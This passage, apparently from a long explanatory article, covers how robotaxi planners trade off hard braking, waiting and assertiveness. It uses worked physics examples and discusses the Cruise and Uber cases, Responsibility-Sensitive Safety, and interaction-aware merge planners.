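In this example, both cars travel at 14 metres per second (about 31 mph) and the robotaxi makes an emergency stop, braking at 8 m/s². The follower reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes less hard, at 6 m/s². The formula then gives a minimum headway of about 1.8 seconds, or 25 metres. A driver two seconds behind stops with three metres to spare. One who is 1.5 seconds behind hits the robotaxi at 7 m/s (16 mph), and one who is a second behind hits it at 11.5 m/s (26 mph).

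If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the same driver one second behind never comes closer than about seven metres. Even at 8 m/s², the robotaxi can brake for about one second and then continue at the reduced speed without contact, but if it brakes for much longer, the cars collide. A false alarm that the software corrects within half a second may therefore only frighten the driver behind, while one that brings the car to a standstill can cause an injury.

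If a robotaxi brakes hard for a child in the road and is hit from behind, stopping was still the right decision. The driver behind would have the same time and distance to stop if the robotaxi had braked for a child who wasn't there, and in many cases the law would blame that driver for following too closely either way. But when there is no child, the crash would not have happened without the robotaxi's mistake, so both vehicles contributed to it, even if only one driver is legally at fault.

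Favarò and colleagues' finding that the test car was not at fault in 22 of 26 crashes therefore doesn't show whether its driving contributed to them. The narratives in crash reports may be unreliable too, because the operators write them. Jang had a language model read the federal narratives and judge which vehicle had struck the other. According to the separate record of contact points, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes, but the model's judgment matched that record in only seven of them.

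### Cruise's hard braking

The Cruise case is the clearest evidence that a robotaxi's braking can contribute to such crashes. On 12 December 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Cruise's fleet, then an estimated 242 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) describes three reports in which a Cruise car braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, and that road user then hit the back of the car. Two people were injured. All three cars had a safety driver on board. The evaluation also covered Cruise cars that had become immobilised in the street, which NHTSA treated as a separate problem that similarly created an unexpected obstacle.

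Braking for someone behind seems counterproductive, since it takes away the room that person needs. Cruise later gave three causes in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). The software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind. The sensors could lose precision when someone was that close. The software could also react mistakenly to a supposed risk ahead that had nothing to do with the follower. In the first case, a car that expects a cyclist to pass it and cut in might brake to make room, and then be in the way when the cyclist stays behind.

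NHTSA collected documents and videos from Cruise for eleven months and also asked five other operators for information. On 29 February 2024, Cruise gave the agency data that it said showed its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The filing doesn't include those data. Even if Cruise was right about the frequency, its cars could still have had a fault that caused crashes. On 17 July, NHTSA asked the company to file a recall to close the case.

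Cruise's August recall covered all 1,194 of its vehicles in the United States and every software version from before 14 May 2024, when the company resumed supervised driving after a pause of more than six months. Cruise had already put the remedy in place by changing its perception, prediction and planning software during 2023 and the pause.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the evaluation on 20 August 2024, gives the fullest count. Cruise's software had made its cars brake hard 7,632 times. NHTSA concluded that the company's cars had contributed to ten reported crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a group that includes cyclists. None of the immobilised cars it reviewed had led to a crash or injury.

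Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760. The risk of a needless hard stop could be considerably higher, because NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as deceleration rate, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, and many of the stops were presumably justified. Still, the figure suggests rear-end risk is large enough to affect the threshold for braking.

The Cruise case doesn't show that the company should have accepted more risk of hitting things ahead. Two of the three causes were errors of prediction or perception, and in the third the software responded to a danger it had misjudged. Better estimates would prevent such stops, and NHTSA cited company data showing fewer hard-braking incidents after Cruise's updates.

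### Uber's one-second delay

Uber delayed braking in its test cars to deal with false alarms. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this "action suppression". *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* quotes an NTSB passage saying Uber told investigators it was concerned about false alarms causing "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*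 reports that the car in the deadly crash could still have braked to lessen the impact when the suppression began.

The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. That left the operator as the safeguard. The operator began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked only after it.

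The 14 m/s car in the earlier example can illustrate the effect of such a delay, although the speeds and distances are not those in Tempe. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and the car brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it stops in about 12 metres. If it waits one second before braking, it covers 14 metres at full speed, brakes over the remaining six, and hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s, or 22 mph.

The car could also brake moderately while it checks. If it slows at 3 m/s² during a one-second check and then brakes fully, it reaches the pedestrian at about 1 m/s. If the alarm is false and it releases the brakes after that second, the driver one second behind still has about ten metres of space. These figures assume a dry road and a check that takes only one second, but they show that a planner can reduce the danger from behind without waiting to confirm a pedestrian before it starts braking.

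## Why does waiting for certainty stop a vehicle from moving?

A robotaxi that moves only when it is certain the way is clear may not move at all in busy traffic. A turn or a merge takes several seconds, during which other road users can speed up, slow down or change direction, so the car has to start before it can rule out every conflict. Engineers who built robots for crowded rooms had the same problem and found that better sensors solve only part of it.

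### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described what they called the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

The planner predicts each person's path separately, without accounting for how people will react to the robot. It extends their current motion into the future, but any error in the estimate grows with time, so each predicted path widens into a region where the person might be. The planner rejects every route that crosses one of these regions. As it looks further ahead, the regions spread until they meet and no route remains.

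The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose oncoming cars travel at 15 metres per second (34 mph) and pass every four seconds, so they are 60 metres apart. The planner allows for each driver braking or accelerating at up to 2 m/s², so after t seconds a car may be up to t² metres ahead of or behind its expected position. That is 1 metre after one second, 9 metres after three and 25 metres after five. After about five and a half seconds, the possible positions cover the whole lane, although drivers who kept a steady speed would still have about 55 metres of clear road between them.

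One remedy is to keep the regions small, either by modelling people's movement better or by taking into account that the robot will measure again a moment later. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that this works when there are few people, but argues that it fails in a dense crowd even if the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk. He scores each route by its length plus a penalty for any collision, so lower scores are better. Each extra person leaves less free floor, so the best route's score rises, and in a dense enough crowd even that route is unacceptable. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because the robot must then allow more floor for each person.

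Knowing people's paths exactly here means knowing where they would walk if they ignored the robot, but real people make room for each other. In Trautman's example, a row of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot. They would part to let it through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go round all of them. In one trial, a robot swerved so far to make way for people that it hit a wall.

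A robotaxi faces the equivalent problem when it has to merge into a line of cars 1.5 seconds apart. Even if it measured every car's speed perfectly, it would find no room. Room appears when another driver slows down, which one may well do after seeing the robotaxi indicate and edge over. Better sensors would shrink the regions in the earlier example, but they can't make another driver give way.

Trautman tested several planners in a Caltech dining hall at busy times, in 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best one, which predicted that people and the robot would avoid each other. Overcautious predictions therefore led to dangerous swerves as well as delay. The best planner did about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. The test was forgiving, because a wrong guess about who will step aside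 does far less harm with a slow robot among people on foot than at 30 mph. Trautman also warns against assuming that everyone will yield to any path the robot picks, which he thinks would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Interaction-aware planners for road vehicles have to avoid both ignoring cooperation and assuming too much of it.

### How long a cautious car waits for a gap

Waiting times can grow very long even when the planner predicts oncoming traffic perfectly. The critical gap is the shortest time gap between oncoming vehicles that a driver will accept. Suppose that oncoming vehicles arrive at random, at an average rate of q per second, and that a car needs a critical gap of T seconds. The chance that any one gap is long enough is e^(−qT), so the car rejects an average of e^(qT) − 1 gaps before it can go. The rejected gaps last 1/q − T/(e^(qT) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying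 the two gives

mean wait = (e^(qT) − 1)/q − T.

At 900 oncoming vehicles an hour, q is 0.25 per second, with these results:

| Critical gap | Share of gaps long enough | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 seconds | 36% | 3 seconds |
| 6.5 seconds | 20% | 10 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 11% | 25 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 5% | 64 seconds |

If the shortest gap in traffic that a car will accept (its critical gap) is about three times as long, the car waits 21 times as long. Heavier traffic also makes the wait much longer. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, a car that needs a 6.5-second gap waits 43 seconds on average, and one that needs a 12-second gap waits 13 minutes.

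The shortest gap in the table, 4.1 seconds, is the one for human drivers. It is the base critical gap for a left turn off a major street, such as an unprotected left, in the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference for traffic engineers, according to Bentley's *CUBE CONNECT Edition Help*, a guide to traffic-modelling software. Road designers allow a longer gap. TxDOT's *13.5.6 Case F-Left turns from the major road*, part of the Texas road design rules, uses 5.5 seconds for a passenger car to work out how far a turning driver must be able to see. At 900 vehicles an hour, waiting for a 5.5-second gap would take about six seconds.

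Ordinary precautions can raise the gap a planner requires well above 4.1 seconds. To have 4.1 seconds even if the oncoming driver accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout, the planner needs the oncoming car to be 78 metres away instead of 62. At 15 m/s that is a gap of 5.2 seconds, and the average wait nearly doubles. Allowing for a slow start, or for a motorcycle hidden behind a van, increases the required gap further.

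The formula does not account for traffic signals, which bunch vehicles together and leave long gaps between the bunches, so a cautious car may do better than the table suggests. The critical gap of 4.1 seconds is also a starting value, which engineers adjust for the shape of the junction. National Academies research models the gap as depending on factors such as the speed limit and how traffic divides between lanes. A person who has waited for a minute may accept a shorter gap, whereas software with a fixed threshold will not. The formula also leaves out oncoming drivers who slow down to let the car turn.

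It also covers only the car at the front of the queue. When a gap is long enough for several cars, those behind follow at short intervals, and National Academies research recommends values between 2.2 and 3.5 seconds for these. If the interval is 2.2 seconds and every driver accepts a gap of 4.1 seconds, the usual capacity formula for such turns gives about 760 cars an hour from a turning lane facing 900 oncoming vehicles an hour. If every driver insisted on 12 seconds, the lane could pass only about 106. A mixed lane would fall in between, but one very cautious robotaxi at the front still holds up everyone behind it.

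### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Since a car can't wait for certainty, its engineers have to decide which dangers it may disregard. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a formal way to do this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a car surrounded by others on a motorway. Nothing it does can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and the only way to avoid ever being in that position is to stay in the car park. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

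The model borrows from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their version to match how people understand that duty and to let engineers verify that a car obeys it. They also want it to be useful, because very defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Their example of a careful but useless rule is one that lets a car change lanes only if it would fit without anyone else adjusting. Trautman's robot froze because it, too, assumed that others would not adjust.

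RSS expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A car should not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It should not insist on its right of way when others fail to yield. It should take care where it can't see well, and it should avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

Under the rule on right of way, a car that has priority at a green light must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to do so. The rule also allows some assertiveness. The car may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, assuming the pedestrian will stay there, but must brake if the pedestrian steps out far enough ahead.

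RSS also lets a car without priority enter a junction if the driver who has priority can stop in time. Suppose that this driver is approaching at 15 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds before responding, and then brakes at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 65 metres, or a little over four seconds of travel at the original speed. With these values, RSS would let a robotaxi take roughly the same gap that a human driver accepts.

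The best-known part of RSS is its minimum following distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during that time and then brakes at a_min or harder. The front car brakes at a_max at most. This is the stopping calculation from the rear-end example, with the robotaxi now as the follower and an added allowance for acceleration before it responds.

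For example, a car may be following another at 15 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 14 metres. If the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, it covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s. If engineers assume that it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 metres to stop, so the minimum distance between the cars is about 26 metres, or 1.7 seconds of travel. They may instead assume 6 m/s² for the same car and brakes, in which case it needs 21 metres and the minimum distance falls to 15 metres, or one second.

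The choice also affects lane changes. If the driver behind needs the same distance, a robotaxi joining a lane must have that much room both ahead and behind. If cars are five metres long and arrive at random at 1,800 an hour, about 13% of gaps are large enough under the 4 m/s² assumption and 26% under the bolder 6 m/s² assumption.

The safety proof works by induction. As long as the distance is at least the minimum, the rear car may drive as it likes. When the distance becomes too short, the car has the response time to react and must then brake at a_min or harder until the distance is safe again. Each dangerous period begins at the minimum distance, which is long enough for this braking to prevent a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and conclude that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules. *Slow Down,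 Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking mathematical proofs about moving systems, to prove that no collisions occur in forward motion.

### How much do the assumptions decide?

A proof of this kind holds only if its assumptions about other people are correct. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs nearly 29 metres and has only 26. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know how hard the front car is able to brake. A very high value for a_max would cover almost every case, but the rear car would then have to treat each car ahead as if it were standing still, which would raise the distance in the example to 40 metres. They say that such parameters determine the balance between sound assumptions and useful driving, so under RSS whoever sets the parameters also decides how assertively the car drives.

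Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how much conditions can change the following distance a car needs. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the research. How well a following car can brake depends on its tyres, its brakes, the slope and the road surface under each wheel. For two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), the researchers calculate a following distance of about 40 metres when both can brake well. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip, the distance is 727 metres. A car that always planned for ice would be safe but, in their view, annoyingly timid.

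Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still slowing. If the front car in the example can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula allows a distance of zero, but the rear car would need almost two metres because it closes in before its stronger braking takes effect. The original proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but Koopman and colleagues' extended formula does.

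Needless braking is a gap in the model that matters more for robotaxis. RSS limits how hard the front car may brake but doesn't require a good reason for braking. A car like Cruise's could brake for nothing at 6 m/s² and still satisfy the example's rule on following distance, even if the driver behind was too close to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't make the front car respond to someone approaching fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) also used deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, and found that RSS can permit a car to help cause a crash between others.

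Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask regulators to set the unknown values, which could differ between robots and human drivers, and between dry and icy roads. In *Vision Zero* (2019), the same three engineers repeat that the guarantee depends on everyone complying. They add that it also holds for other braking patterns, so a developer could choose a different pattern and calculate the distance it requires.

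Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as dry level road or icy hills, each with its own worst case, so that the car keeps a long distance only where the conditions call for it. They apply the same idea to hidden pedestrians. If a planner treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out, traffic would never move, but a ball rolling into the street is a good reason to slow to a crawl. The proof now holds only if the car has recognised the conditions correctly. They accept that this remains a matter of probability, but engineers can test it.

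IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, adopts part of the Mobileye proposal. It lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake and how long a driver might take to respond. It doesn't set values for them, so two companies could both follow the standard while one company's car keeps 15 metres from the vehicle ahead and the other's keeps 26.

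## How do planners negotiate merges, unprotected turns and four-way stops?

A planner negotiates by predicting how another driver will respond to its possible moves and using those predictions to choose one. How assertively the car drives depends mostly on how its software models the other driver and how much weight it gives to that driver's inconvenience. Researchers have built such interaction-aware planners in several ways, but nearly all published results come from simulation, recorded traffic or small groups of people in driving simulators.

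One merge can show how the methods differ. A robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) in a lane that ends in 100 metres. The cars in the lane it must join are too close together to let it in, so somebody has to slow down, perhaps the driver just behind the robotaxi in that lane.

### Planning around the other driver's response

A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle will wait for it to pass. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argued in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* that this makes automated cars defensive and hard to read, because it ignores how a car's actions affect other drivers. Their planner uses those effects.

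It first needs a model of what human drivers want. The researchers get one through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded driving to a reward function that would explain it. For each trajectory the robotaxi might follow, the planner then calculates the response that would give the human driver the highest reward. Finally, it picks the trajectory that turns out best for the robotaxi once the human has responded. In the notation of Sadigh and colleagues, slightly simplified, the planner chooses its own actions u_R to maximise

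R_R(x, u_R, u_H*), where u_H* is the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

Here x is the current position and speed of both cars, R_R is the robot's reward and R_H the human's.

At our merge, the planner predicts that if the robotaxi moves over, the other driver will brake rather than collide with it, so it rates moving over as both safe and quick. In the researchers' simulations, the car merged ahead of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to make another driver move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them individually, whereas Google's engineers had deliberately programmed their cars to edge forward.

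The method can fail badly when the other driver isn't paying attention. Suppose the other car is travelling at 17 m/s and the robotaxi merges 8 metres ahead of it at 15 m/s. If the driver reacts within a second and brakes at 2 m/s², the cars never come closer than 5 metres. If the driver looks away and neither car changes speed, they collide after four seconds.

Even when the prediction is right, the planner incurs no penalty for making the other driver brake, so it does nothing to avoid this. It will cut in most readily ahead of people it can rely on to brake, so cautious drivers will have to give way most often.

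### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, took up this second problem. Cars that only stayed out of people's way could safely have selfish objectives. Once planners could predict how people would respond, the researchers argue, the same objectives started to make cars too aggressive. Their solution adds a courtesy term to the planner's cost function:

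total cost = C_self + λ × max(0, C_human − C_alternative).

C_self covers the robotaxi's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. C_human is the other driver's cost given what the robotaxi does, and C_alternative is what that cost would have been otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the difference between these two costs matters. The formula penalizes the robotaxi for making the other driver worse off but doesn't reward it for making them better off, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains.

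The table applies this to our merge, with made-up costs. The robotaxi can merge ahead and leave a small gap, speed up to leave a larger one, or drop in behind.

| Choice | Cost to robotaxi | Extra cost to other driver | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, small gap | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Ahead, large gap | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Behind | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

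When the courtesy weight λ is zero, the robotaxi cuts in close to the other driver. Above λ = 1/3 it still goes first but leaves more room, and above λ = 2 it lets the other driver pass. In simulations, Sun and colleagues likewise found that as they raised the weight, their car left a larger gap and the human braked less. When the human's car started out a little faster, the courteous car merged behind it.

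The result also depends on which alternative the planner uses for comparison. Sun and colleagues tried three: the robot car isn't there, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. They tested these with a human driver turning right into the path of a robot car going straight. The robot car slowed down under the first two alternatives. Under the third, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the robot car could go first and still count as courteous.

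A high courtesy weight can also produce odd behaviour. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the robot car's lane while a human driver approached from the other direction. The robot car reversed to hold back a third car behind it until the human driver had passed. Its courtesy term covered only the human driver, not the third car. At our merge, a term that covered only the driver in the target lane would likewise leave out everyone queuing behind the robotaxi.

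The researchers also checked whether people drive this way. They took 153 lane changes from video recordings of a Californian motorway, fitted cost functions to 100 of them and tested the results on the other 53. With the courtesy term, the planned paths were closer to the human drivers' paths and left more space for the driver behind. This supports the idea that people consider the trouble they cause other drivers. But Sun and colleagues doubt that copying human drivers would give the right value for λ. They suggest that designers could set it higher than a human's, especially when nobody is in the car. An empty robotaxi on its way to a pickup could then give way more often than one with a passenger.

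### Game-theoretic planners

In Sadigh and colleagues' method, the robotaxi moves and the human driver responds. A real driver may also try to influence the robotaxi, for instance by speeding up to close the gap. Game-theoretic planners can allow for this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, combined such a game with a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It expresses a person's concern for others as an angle φ:

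utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward.

An egoistic driver has an angle of about 0° and considers only their own reward. A driver at 45° gives equal weight to their own reward and the other person's, and a driver at 90° considers only the other person's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose making room at our merge lowers the other driver's reward by 2 units and raises the robotaxi's by 3. The driver slows down if 3 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which happens at angles above about 34°. A driver at 45° therefore lets the robotaxi in, and an egoistic one doesn't. The planner estimates the angle by predicting what drivers with different angles would do and comparing the predictions with how the other car is moving. It then calculates the equilibrium for the most likely angle. Designers can also choose an angle for the robotaxi, and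 Schwarting and colleagues suggest making the robotaxi more competitive while it merges.

In tests on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, a game between purely egoistic drivers reduced the squared error in predicted position by 5% compared with a model in which drivers don't react to each other. The reduction was 18% with the single angle that best fitted each driver, and 25% when the angle was updated during the merge. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting drivers care about each other to different degrees.

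In the study's detailed merge example, the other driver first looked egoistic, then dropped back to make room, and looked egoistic again once the merge was over. Because the angle can change within seconds, it describes a driver's behavior at that moment better than their personality. The estimate was also vague until the cars began to affect each other, so a robotaxi may have to start merging before it can estimate the other driver's angle well.

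Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, use a more direct setting, an aggressiveness κ between 0 and 1:

running cost = (1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × efficiency cost.

At κ = 1, the safety cost disappears from this sum altogether, and only the planner's separate constraints still restrain the car.

In one test, three automated cars turned left at a simulated junction without signals. The driving software ran on dedicated hardware connected to the simulation, and no human took part. The first car had κ = 0.8. In the version of the game in which one car leads and the other follows, the shortest time to collision between the first two cars was 5.43 seconds when the second had κ = 0.5, and 0.80 seconds when it had κ = 0.9. (For crossing paths, this measure is the difference between the times at which the cars would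 reach the crossing point.) The first car's setting was the same in both cases, so an acceptable κ depends on how the other cars drive. Two companies could each tune a car that does well among patient drivers, and the cars might still have trouble when they meet each other.

A planner can also adjust to how much risk other drivers seem willing to take. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that estimates this from five seconds of a driver's speeding, overtaking and lane changes. The planner yields to aggressive drivers and keeps further away from them. This is sensible in a single encounter, but it also rewards aggressive driving.

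### Nudge, watch, then commit or withdraw

The robotaxi can learn about the other driver by moving a little and watching the response. It indicates, drifts towards the lane line and checks whether the other car slows. If the car slows enough, the robotaxi merges ahead of it; otherwise, it stays in its lane and drops back.

Suppose that half of all drivers in this position would yield. In any given second, a driver who will yield has an 80% chance of slowing noticeably, while one who won't yield has a 10% chance of slowing, perhaps because of traffic ahead. One second of slowing then multiplies the odds that the driver will yield by eight, from even to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. If the car doesn't slow in that second, the probability falls to 18%.

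If a missed conflict is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, as in the first section's example, the robotaxi needs odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that there is no conflict before it commits. Three seconds of slowing by the other driver give 512 to 1, and four give 4,096 to 1. The robotaxi needs 37.5 metres to stop at 3 m/s², which leaves 62.5 metres of its lane in which to watch the other driver. It covers that distance in just over four seconds, which is barely enough time. The calculation also overstates the evidence by treating each second as independent. A driver who slows down to read a road sign would produce four encouraging observations in a row without having noticed the robotaxi.

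Engineers often model these decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner can't measure everything that matters and has to estimate probabilities for the rest. As *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) explains, sensors can measure another car's movement accurately, but its driver's intentions and aggressiveness have to be inferred. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants for Autonomous Freeway Driving* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) reports that, in simulated lane changes, a planner that knew every driver's hidden state did significantly better than one that assumed all drivers were alike. Real planners can achieve only part of that improvement because they can't know a driver's state perfectly.

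A planner can treat the information from a nudge as a benefit in itself. Sadigh and colleagues reward the planner both for progress towards the goal and for reducing entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. If the other driver is equally likely to yield or not, the entropy is one bit, and a one-second nudge in our example removes about 0.4 bits on average. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer study by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), this reward led the car to inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. The car learned about drivers' style and attention significantly better than a planner that only watched.

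Probing has its own risks. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) compared a car that always probed with one that was guided on when to probe. When the cars were far enough apart or the robot car was slow, probing saved time with almost no near misses. When the robot car was fast and close, the guided version waited and had significantly fewer near misses than the one that always probed.

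Contingency planning makes sure that a nudge leaves a way out. The planner looks for a first move that it can continue safely whatever the other driver does, and plans a separate continuation for each possibility. If a is the shared first move, b the continuation and p_k the probability of future k, it minimises

c(a) + Σ p_k × min_b c_k(a, b).

The *LookOut* planner from the first section works in this way, with several predicted futures for the whole scene.

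In the table above, merging ahead with a large gap had a cost of 3 and merging behind had a cost of 5. Suppose that withdrawing after a nudge has a cost of 6, because the robotaxi has to brake harder. If the other driver is equally likely to yield or not, and the robotaxi reads the response correctly, nudging has an average cost of 4.5, which is lower than merging behind. A planner limited to one fixed plan would have to drop back at once or rely on the other driver yielding. The contingency planner can try for the gap and still drop back safely if it doesn't open. If fewer than one driver in three yields, the planner doesn't nudge, because the average cost is then higher than that of merging behind.

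### Learned prediction and self-play

Large neural networks can learn such interactions from recordings without an explicit game-theoretic model, but they need to predict the cars jointly. Suppose that the merging car goes first in half of the recorded conflicts, and the car behind goes first in the other half. A model that predicts each car separately gives each a 50% chance of going, and so a 25% chance that both go at once, although this almost never happens in the recordings. A joint model learns that when one car goes, the other waits. The planner can then use it to predict what the other driver will do if the robotaxi merges.

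A model trained on recorded driving can overestimate how likely other drivers are to yield, because human drivers mostly merge when somebody has already made room. If the car behind slowed in 90% of recorded merges, the model may predict a 90% chance of yielding whenever the robotaxi moves over. The true figure could be far lower for a driver who has shown no sign of slowing. The model has learned a correlation between merging and yielding, but the planner needs to predict whether the robotaxi's merge will cause the other driver to yield.

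Self-play doesn't need recordings of people. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy by having copies of it drive 1.6 billion kilometres together on simulated roads. Each copy gains rewards for reaching its destination and loses them for collisions and other faults. The weights of these rewards vary between copies, so a single network learns many driving styles, and the researchers can choose a style afterwards by setting the weights. In simulation, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. It also beat earlier methods on benchmarks built from real traffic.

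At our merge, a policy trained like this has already trained with both pushy and patient versions of itself and learned what tends to happen when it nudges. Because all these versions come from the same training, they may settle on conventions that people don't share, such as treating a slight drift as a firm claim to the gap. Testing against recorded traffic can't fully expose such a misunderstanding, because a recorded driver doesn't respond to the new car.

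### How four-way stops and left turns differ

At a four-way stop, a robotaxi can easily yield after it has started to move. Creeping at 2 m/s, it can stop within 0.7 metres, so it can edge forward, watch and stop again several times without putting anyone in danger. The order of arrival also helps. Schwarting and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which the first to arrive chooses and the next responds.

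Negotiation is difficult when two cars arrive together because there are two equilibria. Either the robotaxi goes and the other driver waits, or the reverse. A planner can calculate either one correctly and still choose the one the other driver doesn't expect. If both cars start and then stop, it remains unclear who will go first. The robotaxi can signal more clearly that it is yielding by backing up slightly, as Sadigh and colleagues' car did, provided nobody is close behind.

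In an unprotected left turn, the robotaxi can safely wait in the middle of the junction, but nudging into the oncoming lane is hazardous because the oncoming cars are moving fast. A driver approaching at 15 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 51 metres to stop. If the robotaxi enters the driver's path when the car is closer than that, finishing the turn may be the only way to avoid a crash. So before it commits, the robotaxi has to infer the other driver's intentions from the car's speed alone. In 2022, a Cruise car crashed during a left turn after wrongly predicting an oncoming car's path. If there are two oncoming lanes, a car that yields in one can also hide a car that doesn't in the other.

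In Schwarting and colleagues' simulation of this turn, the robotaxi waited for two egoistic drivers and turned when an altruistic one slowed down. In Sun and colleagues' version, a selfish car turned at once and forced the human driver to brake, while a courteous one waited until the human had passed. Waiting works when there is only one oncoming car. In steady traffic, a robotaxi with a very high courtesy weight would wait for a gap long enough to inconvenience nobody. If that gap is 12 seconds, it will wait for over a minute on average at 900 oncoming vehicles an hour. Too much courtesy can therefore hold up a robotaxi much as overcautious predictions do in the freezing robot problem.

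### How did people judge these planners?

The most detailed test of Sadigh and colleagues' method with human drivers came nine years after they published it. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) put 20 people, in ten pairs, into a virtual-reality simulator. Each person drove 40 merges, half against their partner and half against a controller using the method. The researchers told participants that their partner would always be driving the other car.

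The controller did nearly as well as a person, judged by who merged first and how often the cars collided. But participants looked at the automated car for significantly longer, which the researchers take as a sign of extra mental effort, and fewer of them felt safe by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 said cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them what the colours meant. One called the two automated cars "aggressive, reckless", and another said the green car didn't seem to know whether to accelerate or stop. Among those who noticed a difference, five said they reacted by taking the initiative and seven by being more careful.

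Participants collided three times with each other and 11 times with the controller. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions, that doesn't show the controller was as safe as a person. The researchers had adapted the controller to their simulator and retuned its weights, and these changes may have caused some of the jerky driving. The simulated cars had no mirrors, and most participants were students or researchers at one Dutch university. Drivers may well find a company's planner quite different.

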